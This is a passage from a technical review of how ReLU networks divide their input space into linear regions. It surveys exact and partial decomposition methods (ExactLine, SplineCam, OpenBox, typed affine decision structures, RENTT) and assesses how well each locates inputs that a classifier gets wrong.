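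Exact coincidences in the weights are a more serious problem for the neighbour search. If a layer contains two identical units, their inequalities are the same, so when the LP relaxes one, the other still holds. The test then marks both as redundant, and the search never crosses that boundary, even though it is real. Every region beyond it could be missing from the list. Gaines and Bi exclude such networks by assumption, and the assumption holds for all but a negligible set of weights. But copied weights, or weights rounded to a few possible values, could well fall into that set. Merging duplicate units before the search solves the simplest case.

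Small changes to the weights are less of a worry. In *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties*, Finkel, Fu and Wu (2026) prove that, for almost all weights of a network without biases, the set of occurring patterns does not change if the weights change by a small enough amount. They expect similar results for networks with biases. The theorem does not specify how small the change must be for a given network, so it does not guarantee that a list remains valid after someone compresses or repairs the network.

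### How regions fit together

The neighbour search also produces a graph with one node per region and a link between any two regions that share a side. Gaines and Bi prove two facts about this graph for fully connected networks, again for all but a negligible set of weights.

The first is that a region has at most $2d$ neighbours on average, however wide or deep the network is. Every side belongs to two regions, so this means there are at most $d$ times as many sides as regions. The proof adds the units one at a time, from the first layer to the last. Suppose the boundary of a new unit consists of $p$ flat pieces, each crossing one existing region. The boundary splits each of those regions in two, which adds $p$ regions, and its pieces are $p$ new sides. It also cuts $q$ existing sides in two, which adds $q$ more sides.

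The new unit's boundary is a $(d-1)$-dimensional surface, divided into $p$ pieces by the $q$ places where it crosses existing sides. If the claim holds in $d-1$ dimensions, then $q \le (d-1)p$. The new unit therefore adds $p$ regions and at most $p + (d-1)p = dp$ sides, so the ratio of sides to regions stays at most $d$.

Measured averages come close to the bound. For five inputs, the bound is 10, and Gaines and Bi found an average of 9.02 neighbours with one layer of 16 units and 9.80 with four. The six regions in the square have 14 neighbours in total, an average of 2.3, against a bound of 4. Individual regions can have many more neighbours than the average, up to one per unit, and regions that contain training data tend to have more than others.

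This bound shows how much of the search is spent on redundant inequalities. In the networks with 64 units and five inputs, the search solves 64 LPs per region to find about ten real sides, so around 85% of the LPs only identify redundant inequalities. A fast way to guess the real sides in advance could make the search several times faster, though it would not reduce the number of regions.

The graph's diameter is the largest number of sides that a shortest route between two regions can cross. For a network of depth $\ell$ with at most $m$ units per layer, the diameter is at most $(m+1)^\ell$, regardless of the number of inputs.

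With one layer, a straight line crosses each of the $m$ hyperplanes at most once, so $m$ crossings are always enough. With two layers, the line passes through at most $m+1$ regions of the first layer. Inside each region the second layer's boundaries are flat, so the line crosses each of them at most once. The total is at most $m + (m+1)m$, which is less than $(m+1)^2$. Each further layer multiplies the bound $(m+1)^2$ by another $m+1$.

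For four layers of 16 units, the bound on the diameter is 83,521, but Gaines and Bi estimate the actual diameter at about 81 for two inputs and 71 for five. The diameter falls even though the number of regions rises from 2,128 to 5 million. So even in the largest networks whose regions they listed completely, a route of at most about 70 crossings connects any correctly classified input to any misclassified one.

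The length of such a route can differ from the number of bits in which the two patterns disagree. A bent boundary may lie between two regions that are both on the same side of it. The route then crosses the boundary twice, while the unit's bit is the same at both ends. Gaines and Bi therefore recommend measuring the distance between two regions by route length rather than by differing bits.

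## Partial decompositions for larger networks

Restricting the search to a line, a plane or a dataset still gives exact regions, but only some of them. Alternatively, ignoring the on/off states of some layers gives fewer, larger regions, but the network is no longer linear on each of them.

### Along a line

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) presents the ExactLine algorithm. Given a network and two inputs, $Q$ and $R$, it finds every point on the segment between them where the network changes from one affine map to another.

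The algorithm works through the network layer by layer. In the first layer, each preactivation changes at a constant rate along the segment. If unit $i$ has preactivation $q_i$ at $Q$ and $r_i$ at $R$, it reaches zero at the fraction

$$\alpha_i = \frac{-q_i}{r_i - q_i}$$

of the way from $Q$ to $R$. If $\alpha_i$ lies between 0 and 1, the unit switches there and the algorithm adds a breakpoint. Otherwise the unit stays in one state along the whole segment. Between two breakpoints, the layer's output again moves along a straight line, so the algorithm can repeat the calculation for the next layer on each piece. Max-pooling works in a similar way, with a breakpoint wherever a different value becomes the largest.

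As an example, take the six-region network with units $h_1$, $h_2$ and $t$, and the segment from $Q = (0.1, 1)$ to $R = (1, 0.4)$. The preactivation of $h_1$ rises from 0.1 to 0.4. It would be zero at $\alpha = -1/3$, which is outside the segment, so $h_1$ never switches. The preactivation of $h_2$ rises from $-0.9$ to 0.6, so $h_2$ switches on at $\alpha = 0.6$. The score $s$, which is the preactivation of $t$, is $-0.05$ at $Q$, 0.31 at $\alpha = 0.6$ and $-0.05$ at $R$. So $t$ switches on at $\alpha \approx 0.083$ and off again at $\alpha \approx 0.944$. The network predicts class B at both ends but class A along 86% of the segment.

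Every class score changes at a constant rate within a piece, so the scores at the breakpoints are enough to locate every change of predicted class.

With $l$ layers of $n$ ReLUs, the number of pieces could grow like $n^l$. In practice, most units never switch between active and inactive along a given segment, and Sotoudeh and Thakur report that the algorithm often takes only seconds for networks with more than 60,000 units. This fits Hanin and Rolnick's result that the number of regions a line crosses usually grows roughly in proportion to the number of units. For three classifiers of CIFAR-10 photographs, the segment from a black image to a test image had on average about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 pieces.

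Sotoudeh and Thakur also examined ACAS Xu, a network that advises an aircraft which way to turn to avoid another plane. They moved the other plane along a line in a head-on scenario and found a stretch of "strong left" advice inside a longer stretch of "weak left". A plot made from sampled points had missed it. By combining many lines, they also found an area behind the aircraft where the network advised a weak left turn towards an intruder on the left. Denser sampling might have revealed both problems, but nobody knows in advance how dense the samples need to be.

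Sampling did better in another of their tests. Integrated gradients is a method for estimating how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. It averages the network's gradient along a line, and the gradient is constant within each piece, so ExactLine can compute the average exactly. On CIFAR-10, the usual approximation was wrong by 24% to 45%. By comparing against the exact answer, Sotoudeh and Thakur found that a better sampling rule came within 5% using about 92 to 223 points on average, excluding images that needed more than 1,000. That is far fewer points than there are pieces, so the exact method was most useful for checking a method that needs less computation.

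Sotoudeh and Thakur then looked around test images and found many boundaries between linear regions on the way from an image to its adversarial example, a copy changed very slightly so that the network misclassifies it. This contradicts the assumption behind a well-known explanation of adversarial examples, due to Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, that both images lie in the same linear region. For normally trained networks, the adversarial direction typically crossed 1.36 times as many boundaries as a random direction on MNIST and 1.78 times as many on CIFAR-10. The gradient also changed so much between the two images that the network was not approximately linear there.

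Networks trained with DiffAI to resist such attacks had only about a third as many pieces as normal networks along the same lines. Sotoudeh and Thakur say the same of PGD, another robust training method, but in their results PGD networks had fewer pieces than normal ones on CIFAR-10 and slightly more on MNIST.

ExactLine checks only the points on the line, which leaves out nearly all of the input space. Many points on the line are also blends of two images, and a blend of a cat and a truck has no correct class.

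### On a plane

*SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) does the same for a polygon in a plane, and the result can be drawn. The user typically picks three images to define the plane, and the program proceeds as follows.

1. The boundary of each first-layer unit meets the plane in a straight line. Compute where these lines cross one another and the sides of the polygon.
2. Sort the crossing points along each line and join neighbouring ones. The result is a graph of points and edges.
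3. Find the regions that the edges enclose. Start with an edge on the side of the polygon and search for the shortest route between its ends that does not use the edge itself. The edge and the route together surround one region. Continue from the edges of that route, using each interior edge twice, once for the region on either side.
4. Compute the local affine map in each region. Inside the region, the boundaries of the next layer's units are straight lines too, so repeat the steps there for each further layer.

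No step needs an LP, because finding where two lines cross only requires solving two equations. There are also far fewer regions than in higher dimensions, at most about $n^2/2$ for $n$ lines.

To draw the decision boundary of a classifier with a single score $s$, SplineCam takes the formula for $s$ in each region, sets $s = 0$ to get a straight line, and keeps the part of the line inside the region. Together these parts make up the whole decision boundary on the polygon. In the four-triangle network, they form the kinked line found earlier. With more classes, the same calculation works for the difference between two class scores, as long as we discard the parts where a third class scores higher.

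This also makes it easy to generate inputs that lie exactly on the decision boundary. Humayun and colleagues drew a plane through a handwritten 3 that an MNIST classifier had labelled as a 2, then sampled images from the boundary between the two digits. Some were clearly 3s to a human eye, which suggests that the boundary is in the wrong place. The original error was already known from the image's label, but SplineCam showed how the network behaves around that image.

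SplineCam found about 132,600 regions in 134 seconds for a single layer of 1,000 units with 8,002 inputs. Deep networks take longer. The supplement to *SplineCam* lists three planes through a cat classifier, each with between 60,000 and 120,000 regions, which took 5 to 14 minutes on a machine with eight graphics processors. Finding about 1,000 regions for VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, took seven minutes. The pictures of VGG networks show modified versions in which the researchers replaced max-pooling with simpler operations.

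The supplement tests whether one plane is representative of the others, using 20 random planes through each of five training images. The average region size varied between planes less than a tenth as much as region sizes varied within a plane, and the supplement concludes that a single plane may be enough for such statistics. This is weak evidence, because an average over many regions will nearly always vary less than the regions themselves. Planes with equally large regions could also contain very different errors.

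Balestriero and colleagues list an efficient extension to slices with more dimensions as future work.

### On a dataset

Most points on a line or plane are inputs that nobody would give the classifier, so we can instead look only at regions that contain real inputs. We run the network on each input in a dataset, record its activation pattern and group the inputs that share one. If the inputs have labels, we can count the misclassified ones in each group. This takes little more computation than running the network on the dataset, and it works for deep networks with high-dimensional inputs.

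Listing only the regions that contain data misses nearly all regions. A bigger problem is that most of the regions it does find contain only one input. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) measures this for networks with three hidden layers that classify MNIST digits. Each network's input was between 2 and 20 numbers per image, chosen to preserve as much of the variation between images as possible. The table gives the number of regions that 10,000 test images occupied, divided by 10,000. A value of 1 means that every image had a region to itself.

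| Units per layer | 2 inputs | 5 inputs | 10 inputs | 20 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.012 | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.103 |
| 15 | 0.049 | 0.518 | 0.743 | 0.783 |
| 25 | 0.124 | 0.874 | 0.954 | 0.979 |
| 50 | 0.317 | 0.987 | 0.998 | 1.000 |

In a network with 10 inputs and only 150 hidden units (50 per layer), at least 99.6% of the images were alone in their region. The same happens with small datasets. In a network with three layers of 25 units that classified breast tumours, 84% of the 114 test cases were alone in their region.

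A region with one labelled input has an error rate of either 0% or 100%. This rate is little help in predicting whether the network will misclassify the next input, which will probably fall in a region with no labelled inputs.

Sparse regions can also make a network appear to have learned something. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* estimates how many bits of information an input's region gives about the input's true class. If every input has its own region, the region identifies the input and therefore its class, so the estimate reaches its maximum regardless of what the network has learned.

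As a control, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels for a problem with two inputs and seven classes. A network with three layers of 25 units classified only 15.9% of the inputs correctly. Knowing which of its regions an input fell in still appeared to give 2.43 of a possible 2.64 bits of information about the true class. Nearby points usually belong to the same class in this problem, so any division of the plane into small enough pieces would be informative. An apparent link between regions and errors needs a similar control.

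One possible remedy is to merge regions with similar linear maps. If $A$ and $A'$ are the matrices of effective weights up to the last hidden layer in two regions, the method merges the regions when the same units of that layer are on and

$$\frac{\lVert A - A' \rVert}{\frac{1}{2}\left(\lVert A \rVert + \lVert A' \rVert\right)} \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\lVert A \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Values of $\varepsilon$ between 0.2 and 0.5 worked best.

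On MNIST with 10 or more inputs, merging regions at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ lowered the estimate to between 0.27 and 0.43 bits below the maximum for networks with 15 units per layer. With 50 units per layer, the estimate stayed within 0.004 bits of the maximum because nearly every region had a clearly different map. Merging therefore fails in the larger networks, where it is most needed. It also ignores the constants in the affine maps, so two merged regions can predict different classes.

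### On some of the layers

If we record the states of only some layers, regions that differ only in the other layers merge. In the six-region network, recording only the first layer gives the original four triangles, but the network is not affine in the two where $t$ switches. Recording only $t$ gives two pieces, one for each class. The class A piece combines two formulas for the score, and the class B piece is the non-convex one described earlier.

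Such coarse pieces can still help group inputs, and some methods use last-layer patterns to predict errors. But we can no longer derive one affine map for the whole piece, and a piece defined by later layers may not have a simple shape.

We can treat the output of a hidden layer as the input and record the states of all later layers. This divides the space of the hidden layer's outputs into regions, and the rest of the network is affine on each one. Gaines and Bi did this when they listed regions for the last layers of their digit classifier. However, the earlier layers still transform the images nonlinearly, and many points in the hidden space do not correspond to any image.

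### The polytope lens

Black and colleagues ask whether these hidden-space regions could help explain what a network has learned. Researchers often try to explain a network through single units, but a unit can respond to unrelated things, such as dog noses and metal poles. Another approach uses directions, which are weighted combinations of units, but a direction's meaning can change as the activations grow or shrink. For example, scaling up the hidden activations for a photograph of a cougar led an image classifier to predict a cheetah.

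Neighbouring regions differ in the state of only one unit, so they usually have similar affine maps. Black and colleagues therefore expect groups of nearby regions to have a consistent meaning. They call this view the "polytope lens" and tested three of its predictions on the image classifier InceptionV1 and the language model GPT-2.

**A direction with several meanings should pass through several groups of regions, each with one meaning.** The researchers clustered hidden activations and found that most clusters had a single meaning, such as one type of animal or, in GPT-2, strings of DNA letters. Clustering only the on/off patterns also produced meaningful groups, including one for "http" and "https". They consider the prediction supported. But the clusters mainly show that similar inputs have similar activations, which is not surprising. When they extracted directions from one layer of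 GPT-2 with a standard method, most of those also had a single meaning, so the test gives little reason to prefer regions to directions.

The researchers tested the prediction that there are more boundaries between inputs with different meanings. For pairs of images, they counted the units whose states differed and divided by the distance between the activations. In the trained InceptionV1, this density was higher between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was small but statistically clear, and it increased towards the output. An untrained network did not show this difference. This is good evidence that training affects where the boundaries go, but the experiment did not compare correct predictions with wrong ones.

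A direction should keep its meaning until it crosses many boundaries. To test this, they scaled the hidden activations of images up and down. Boundaries were densest about halfway between the original activation and zero, but when they scaled the activations up, the predicted class often changed in places with few boundaries. They consider the hypothesis only partly supported. When looking for errors, then, a low density of boundaries does not guarantee that the predicted class is stable.

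Critics object that every ReLU network has polytopes, even one with random weights, so their existence reveals nothing about what the network has learned. Directions may also explain more. Researchers who use directions assume only that the network's nonlinear layers turn meaningful directions into other meaningful directions, not that the whole network is linear. We can also imagine adding a "sunny day" direction to the activations for a duck, but it is unclear how to combine two polytopes in this way. Transformers also rescale their activations before each block, which preserves directions but could move an activation into a different polytope.

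Black and colleagues see polytopes as a refinement of directions, and the two views agree inside a single polytope. They accept that rescaling may favour the directions view, but point out that if all the boundaries pass through the origin, each polytope is a cone, and rescaling cannot move an activation out of it. They also argue that each layer is nonlinear, so a full explanation has to deal with the nonlinearity somewhere.

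The comparison with untrained networks partly answers the objection about random weights, because it concerns where the boundaries lie, not whether they exist. The objection about combining regions still stands. Black and colleagues concede that polytopes do not yet let us break a network down into features we can understand separately, and they are unsure whether the gains justify the extra complexity.

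### Language models

Since a softmax transformer has no exact linear regions, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks* counts the regions of the piecewise linear functions that such a transformer can approximate. With suitable weights, a transformer of fixed size can approximate functions with any number of regions, so this count sets no limit on how many pieces we would have to examine. Most practical work is therefore on the feed-forward blocks, which process each token (a word or part of a word) separately between attention steps.

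In *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation*, Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar (2023) use the regions of these blocks to detect toxic text. They compute seven numbers for each block. Four describe how many units are on for each token: the average, minimum, maximum and spread over all tokens. The other three are the minimum, average and spread of the distances from tokens to region boundaries. The language model Llama 2 7B has 32 blocks, which gives 224 numbers per text. A linear classifier then uses these numbers to predict whether the text is toxic.

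Because the blocks have smooth activation functions, Balestriero and colleagues interpret membership in a region as a probability. The blocks also have no biases, so their regions are cones, and rescaling a token does not change its region, as Black and colleagues suggested.

The classifier scored 99.2% on a collection of toxic and harmless texts, while the best of six existing detectors scored 82.1%. The score is the probability that a detector ranks a random toxic text above a random harmless one. A faster version using only three blocks scored about 95%.

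The comparison probably makes the method look better than it is. The new classifier learned from the same collection that supplied the test texts, whereas the six models it was compared with were ready-made. In addition, many of the toxic texts were ordinary documents with a toxic sentence inserted at a random place, so a classifier could do well by detecting that a sentence does not belong. Inserting harmless sentences in the same way would test whether the classifier relies on this.

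Balestriero and colleagues also scored 99.9% on a public set of Wikipedia comments, against 98.9% for the best competition entry, and found comments that human raters had clearly mislabelled. This result does not depend on inserted sentences, but the competition was held years before Llama 2 existed. Neither comparison includes a classifier trained on Llama's ordinary hidden activations, which is needed to tell whether the regions themselves matter. Even a perfect detector of this kind would not find a region where the language model makes mistakes, because it averages over all the tokens in a text.

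Grouping tokens by exact pattern again leaves too little data in each group. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) counts patterns in a two-layer transformer with ReLU blocks of 256 units each. Across 220,738 samples, there were 67,313 different patterns in the first block and 145,834 in the second, or about 3.3 and 1.5 samples per pattern. These counts treat each block separately, and grouping by the patterns of both blocks together could only make the groups smaller.

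Some researchers fit regions to the data instead of using activation patterns. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes the hidden activations of Llama and Gemma models as a mixture of overlapping clouds, each with its own local directions. Some clouds contain only a few specific tokens, while others cover a broad theme. In a cloud about genres, for instance, the local directions distinguish subgenres. The user can choose how many clouds there are. But the clouds only summarise where activations lie, so the network need not be linear on any of them.

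*The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026) uses the on/off states to decide whether a token needs nonlinear processing. When enough units in a small "consensus" group agree, the feed-forward block does not help predict the right token and can make the prediction slightly worse. The paper suggests skipping the block for these tokens, which would leave fewer nonlinear steps to analyse.

*Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) recovers sharp regions by replacing each smooth activation function with a small ReLU network that approximates it. If the approximation is close enough, the modified model predicts the same token as the original for every example in a chosen dataset. The two models may predict different tokens on other texts, so an error found in a region of the modified model still has to be checked on the original.

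## Computing exactly which inputs are wrong

A decomposition describes only what a network computes, so to call part of a region wrong, we also need labelled examples, a specification or a reference model that gives the correct class for every input.

A labelled example gives the correct class for only one input. A robustness specification extends that class to all very similar inputs. To compute the complete set of wrong inputs, we need a rule or model that gives the correct class for every possible input. Such a rule or model is rarely available, and anyone who has a fast and correct one could use it instead of the network.

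### The misclassified triangle

Suppose the true rule for the four-region network is "class A if $x_1 + x_2$ is above 1.125, otherwise class B". We can then compare the network's formula in each region with this rule.

The network makes no errors in the top, left and bottom triangles. In the top triangle, the score is $2x_1 + 2x_2 - 2.25$, which is positive exactly where the rule gives class A. In the left and bottom triangles, the network always predicts B, and the rule also gives B because $x_1 + x_2$ is at most 1.

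In the right triangle, where both units are on, the network predicts A only if $x_1 + 3x_2 > 2.25$. It is therefore wrong wherever

$$x_1 + x_2 > 1.125, \qquad x_1 + 3x_2 \le 2.25, \qquad x_1 \le 1.$$

These inequalities describe a triangle with corners $(0.5625, 0.5625)$, $(1, 0.125)$ and $(1, 0.4167)$. Its area is $\tfrac12 \times 0.2917 \times 0.4375 \approx 0.064$, about a quarter of the region's 0.25. Every input in it belongs to class A but gets the label B. For example, $(0.9, 0.3)$ has a sum of 1.2 and a score of $-0.45$. The opposite mistake would require $x_2 > 0.5625$ and $x_1 < 0.5625$, and no such point lies in the right triangle.

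If the true rule were instead "class A if $x_1 + 3x_2$ is above 2.25", the triangles would stay the same, but all the errors would be in the top and left triangles, with none in the right.

Random testing would almost certainly have found a problem here too. Among 100 labelled inputs drawn uniformly at random from the square, about six would be misclassified, and the chance of seeing none is around 0.1%. The exact calculation also gives the border of the misclassified area and proves that the other three regions contain no errors.

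The same calculation works for any piecewise linear reference model. For each region of the network, each region of the reference and each pair of different classes, the wrong inputs form a convex set, and a linear program can check whether it is empty. Checking every combination is difficult because there are so many.

### OpenBox: one linear classifier per region

*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) introduced OpenBox, which turns a ReLU network into a list of linear classifiers. Each entry contains a region's effective weights for every class and the non-redundant inequalities that bound the region.

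The program lists only the regions that contain training data, and adds others when a later input falls into one.

Chu and colleagues tested OpenBox on three small networks. One classified points in a plane, and the other two each distinguished between two types of clothing in Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale photographs.

| Task | Inputs | Hidden units | Patterns found | Conceivable patterns |
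|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a plane | 2 | 22 | 266 | 4.2 million |
| Ankle boots or bags | 784 | 10 | 78 | 1,024 |
| Coats or pullovers | 784 | 10 | 23 | 1,024 |

They also trained versions of the clothing networks with non-negative and mostly small weights, to make the classifiers easier to interpret. The number of patterns fell to 3 for boots and bags and 18 for coats and pullovers, with almost no loss of accuracy. The effective weights now clearly highlighted the collar and breast of a coat and the shoulders of a pullover.

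The regions hardly narrow the search for errors. In the constrained coat network, one region contained 7,874 of the 8,000 training images. The network classified 89.4% of those correctly, so the region held about 835 of the roughly 850 training errors.

Applied to all 8,000 training images, the linear classifier from the network's main region would get at least 88% right, even if it failed on every image from the other regions. Logistic regression, which is also linear, got only 84.7%, so it had not found the best linear classifier for the training set. This suggests a simpler explanation for the network's performance than the one Chu and colleagues suggest. They describe it as "divide and conquer", where a few awkward images end up in regions of their own, which makes the rest easier to separate with a linear classifier.

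Chu and colleagues also use OpenBox to explain individual mistakes. The network labelled one coat a pullover because its scattered mosaic pattern matched more of the pullover weights. It labelled a boot a bag because the boot had bright pixels in the upper left corner, where bags usually have them. These explanations are plausible, but each error was already known from the image's correct label. We can also compute the effective weights for a single image without listing any regions.

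OpenBox described the network better than LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model to the network's predictions on altered copies of an input. On 600 test images per clothing task, OpenBox matched the network's outputs exactly, while LIME's approximations were sometimes far off. Setting the pixels with the largest weights to zero also changed the predictions more when the weights came from OpenBox than when they came from LIME. But OpenBox matches the network's outputs whether or not they are correct.

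### Running the network as a program

Software engineers use symbolic execution to examine every path through a program, including paths that ordinary tests rarely reach. Schlüter and Nolte (2022) explain in *Introduction to Symbolic Execution of Neural Networks* how to apply it to a ReLU network. They first rewrite the network as a program in which each layer is an assignment and each ReLU is an if-statement. The four-region network, with the true rule added at the end, becomes:

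```
h1 = x1 + x2 - 1
if h1 <= 0: h1 = 0
h2 = x1 - x2
if h2 <= 0: h2 = 0
s = 2*h1 - h2 - 0.25
if s > 0: predicted = A, else: predicted = B
if x1 + x2 > 1.125: correct = A, else: correct = B
```

Symbolic execution runs this program without choosing values for $x_1$ and $x_2$. It keeps a formula for each variable and a list of the conditions that hold so far. At each if-statement, it follows both branches, adding the condition to one branch's list and its opposite to the other's. For instance, on the path where both units are on, the formula for $s$ becomes $x_1 + 3x_2 - 2.25$, as in the right triangle.

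Four if-statements could give 16 paths, but nine of these have contradictory conditions. Of the remaining seven, three are in the right triangle, two are in the top one, and one is in each of the other two. The predicted class differs from the correct class on exactly one of the seven, and that path's conditions describe the misclassified triangle.

Each additional ReLU can double the number of paths, a problem called path explosion. Concolic execution avoids this by following only the path that a concrete input takes. Schlüter and Nolte describe how Divya Gopinath and colleagues used concolic execution to find important pixels and adversarial examples in image classifiers. Muhammad Usman and colleagues translated networks into Java so that existing program analysis tools could examine them.

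Following one path means examining one region. According to Schlüter and Nolte, adversarial examples from the same region as the original input resemble it much more closely than those that other methods find. But the region may not contain any. Sotoudeh and Thakur found many region boundaries between test images and their adversarial examples, so searching one region would miss those failures.

### Subtracting one network from another

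In *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations* (2023), Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues collect all the paths into a typed affine decision structure (TADS), which resembles a decision tree. Each inner node tests a linear inequality, and each leaf holds an affine map. The software merges some identical branches and deletes branches that no input can reach.

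We can calculate with these trees, which is their advantage over a list of regions. To subtract one network from another, we attach a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first. Each path through the combined tree then describes the overlap of a region of one network with a region of the other, and at the end of the path we subtract one affine map from the other. If each tree has 1,000 regions, the combined tree can have up to a million, though most of the overlaps may be empty.

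If every remaining leaf is zero, the two networks compute the same function. Otherwise the other leaves show exactly where the outputs differ and by how much. To ignore differences of up to $\varepsilon$ between outputs $f_1$ and $f_2$, we can compute

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(f_1 - f_2 - \varepsilon) + \mathrm{ReLU}(f_2 - f_1 - \varepsilon),$$

which is zero wherever the difference is at most $\varepsilon$.

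For classifiers, we need to compare classes instead of scores. A TADS can do this because its leaves can hold class labels. This lets its output jump from one class to another, unlike the output of a ReLU network.

In the unit square, the size of the difference between the network's score and the reference score doesn't determine whether the network is wrong. The reference score $2x_1 + 2x_2 - 2.25$ is positive exactly where the true rule gives class A. At $(0, 0)$ the two scores differ by 2, the largest difference in the square, but both give class B. At $(0.6, 0.54)$ they differ by only 0.06, but the reference score is positive and the network's is negative, so the network wrongly gives class B.

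Schlüter and colleagues found the same in an experiment with the "exclusive or" (XOR) problem, where the output should be 0 at the corners $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ of the unit square and 1 at the other two. They trained two networks with the same architecture but different training settings, then subtracted one from the other. The difference tree was about twice the size of the original trees. The scores differed by more than 0.3 in only eight regions, all near the centre. But when they converted the scores to classes with a threshold of 0.5, the networks agreed in the centre and disagreed along the borders between the classes.

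The researchers also compared one of the networks with a hand-written reference, "class 1 if $|x_1 - x_2| \ge 0.5$", and obtained a tree identifying every input on which the two disagree. The same kind of calculation gave the misclassified triangle. However, XOR specifies the answer only at the four corners of the square, which infinitely many functions fit. The reference is a sensible choice, but a disagreement with it elsewhere in the square is not necessarily an error.

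A TADS can be exponentially larger than the network it represents, and some of that size may be noise from training. The function $|x_1 - x_2|$ has two linear pieces and needs only two ReLUs, but Schlüter and colleagues could not get networks substantially smaller than theirs to learn the task. They hope that removing this noise will shrink the trees, but acknowledge that the approach is circular if they must build the full tree before they can simplify it.

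### Every failure around one image

No formula gives the correct class for real images, so the same group checked robustness instead. In *The power of typed affine decision structures*, Nolte, Schlüter and colleagues (2023) take a correctly classified MNIST digit and consider the box of images whose pixels each differ from the original by at most $\varepsilon$. Every image in the box should get the same class as the original. They restrict the tree to this box and replace each leaf with a 1 if its class is right and a 0 if it is wrong. If no input in the box can reach a 0, the network is robust there. Otherwise, the paths to 0 describe all the adversarial examples in the box.

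With 784 pixels, this works only for very small networks. Nolte and colleagues therefore used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a collection of images varies most. An image can then be summarised by its position along the first few directions. They tried this in three ways:

- **Searching a slice.** They keep the original network and look for adversarial examples only along the chosen directions. Any example they find is real, but finding none proves nothing about the rest of the box.
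- **Adding a filter.** They reduce every image to its PCA numbers, rebuild an approximate image and give that to the network. The whole classifier now depends on only a few numbers, so it is possible to prove robustness.
- **Training on the PCA numbers.** They train a smaller network that takes these numbers directly. This recovers much of the accuracy that the filter loses.

For the classifiers that use PCA numbers, the proof needs a link between changes in pixels and changes in these numbers. If no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$, the number for direction $p$ changes by at most

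$$\varepsilon \sum_j |p_j|,$$

because each pixel $j$ contributes at most $\varepsilon |p_j|$. For MNIST, the sum is at most 28, and for the first six directions it is at most about 20. So if the class stays the same whenever the PCA numbers change by up to 0.3, it also stays the same whenever the pixels change by up to $0.3/20 = 0.015$, on a scale from 0 to 1.

A failure in the smaller space does not prove that the classifier fails within the pixel limit, because changing several PCA numbers by up to 0.3 at once may require pixel changes larger than 0.015.

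The experiments used networks with five layers of ten units, trained on the PCA numbers.

| Numbers per image | Test accuracy | Nodes in the tree around one image |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46% | 51 |
| 6 | 74% | about 4,600 |
| 784 (all pixels) | 91% | none reported |

The two-number network correctly classified a handwritten 9, but the tree revealed a nearby area of misclassified inputs. The network labeled an image from this area as a 5, although the image looks almost the same as the original.

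This exactly describes a set of inputs that a network trained on real data gets wrong, but obtaining it required much less accurate classifiers. Even the six-number network misclassifies 26% of test images, compared with 9% for the network that uses every pixel. The six-number network's tree also covers only the neighbourhood of one image, and the specification applies only to images near a labelled example.

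Nolte and colleagues acknowledge that solvers that avoid listing all the pieces can handle larger networks. But a solver typically returns only one counterexample, while the tree contains all of them.

Other specifications do not need labels. A bank could require that changing only an applicant's sex never changes the decision. Schlüter (2025) applies the trees to fairness in his dissertation, *Towards Formal Explainability*, using artificial data with a built-in bias and the UCI Adult data set, drawn from US census records. A fairness rule like the bank's covers the entire input space, but it detects only inconsistency. If two otherwise identical applicants get different decisions, at least one decision is presumably wrong, but the rule does not show which.

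### Decision trees built from the data

*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, by Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), presents RENTT, a more efficient conversion. Each level of the tree tests one hidden unit, so a path from the root to a leaf corresponds to an activation pattern, and the leaf stores the local affine map. Like OpenBox, RENTT creates branches only for patterns that occur in a dataset.

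Monke and colleagues compared RENTT with ECDT, an earlier conversion method, on three small classification datasets. They measured time and memory for networks of increasing size and fitted curves to the results. ECDT's running time grew roughly with the 19th power of the number of hidden units, and RENTT's with a power of 1.3 to 1.5. Extrapolating the curves to 10,000 hidden units suggests that RENTT would take between 3 and 30 minutes and use 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory. Most of the networks in their other experiments had only 12 hidden units, in layers of eight and four, and the largest had 96.

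Much of the saving comes from leaving out branches that the data never reach. The tree gives the same predictions as the network on the data used to build it, but a new input with an unseen pattern reaches a missing branch and gets no prediction. Adding the branch requires going back to the original network.

In larger networks, nearly every new image would need a branch missing from the tree, because almost every image can have a region to itself, as in the larger MNIST networks described earlier. Such a tree mostly records the examples it was built from and cannot rule out errors elsewhere.

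The tree also stores how many examples reach each leaf. Monke and colleagues suggest that the network may need more training data in leaves that few examples reach, but they have not tested whether it makes more mistakes there.

They call the explanations they derive from the trees "ground truth", meaning that the explanations match the network's calculation. For a network trained to compute $|x|$, the tree gives the expected weights of $-1$ for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. If training had produced the wrong function, the tree would have reproduced it just as exactly.

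### Reading thousands of branches

Decision trees are easy to read when they are small and test one feature at a time, such as whether a patient's temperature is above 38 degrees. Schlüter and colleagues argue that a TADS is as easy to understand as a decision tree, but the trees described here test weighted sums of all the features. For an unreduced MNIST image, a single test can have 784 weights.

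The tree with about 4,600 nodes can contain up to 32,000 numbers, because each test has six weights and a constant. The network has roughly 600 weights and biases. Someone who cannot follow the network would probably not find the tree easier, particularly as it covers only a small box around one image. Monke and colleagues call their trees "too complex to understand" and summarise them by how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Schlüter and colleagues suggest making a separate tree for each class, which is usually much smaller.

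Still, nobody has to read the whole tree, because a program can go through the failing branches. It can use LPs to find the failure closest to a given image, and pick one example from each failing branch for a person to inspect. Nolte and colleagues propose using such failures to debug the network or adding them to its training data. A tree with thousands of branches works for these purposes as long as the computer can build it.

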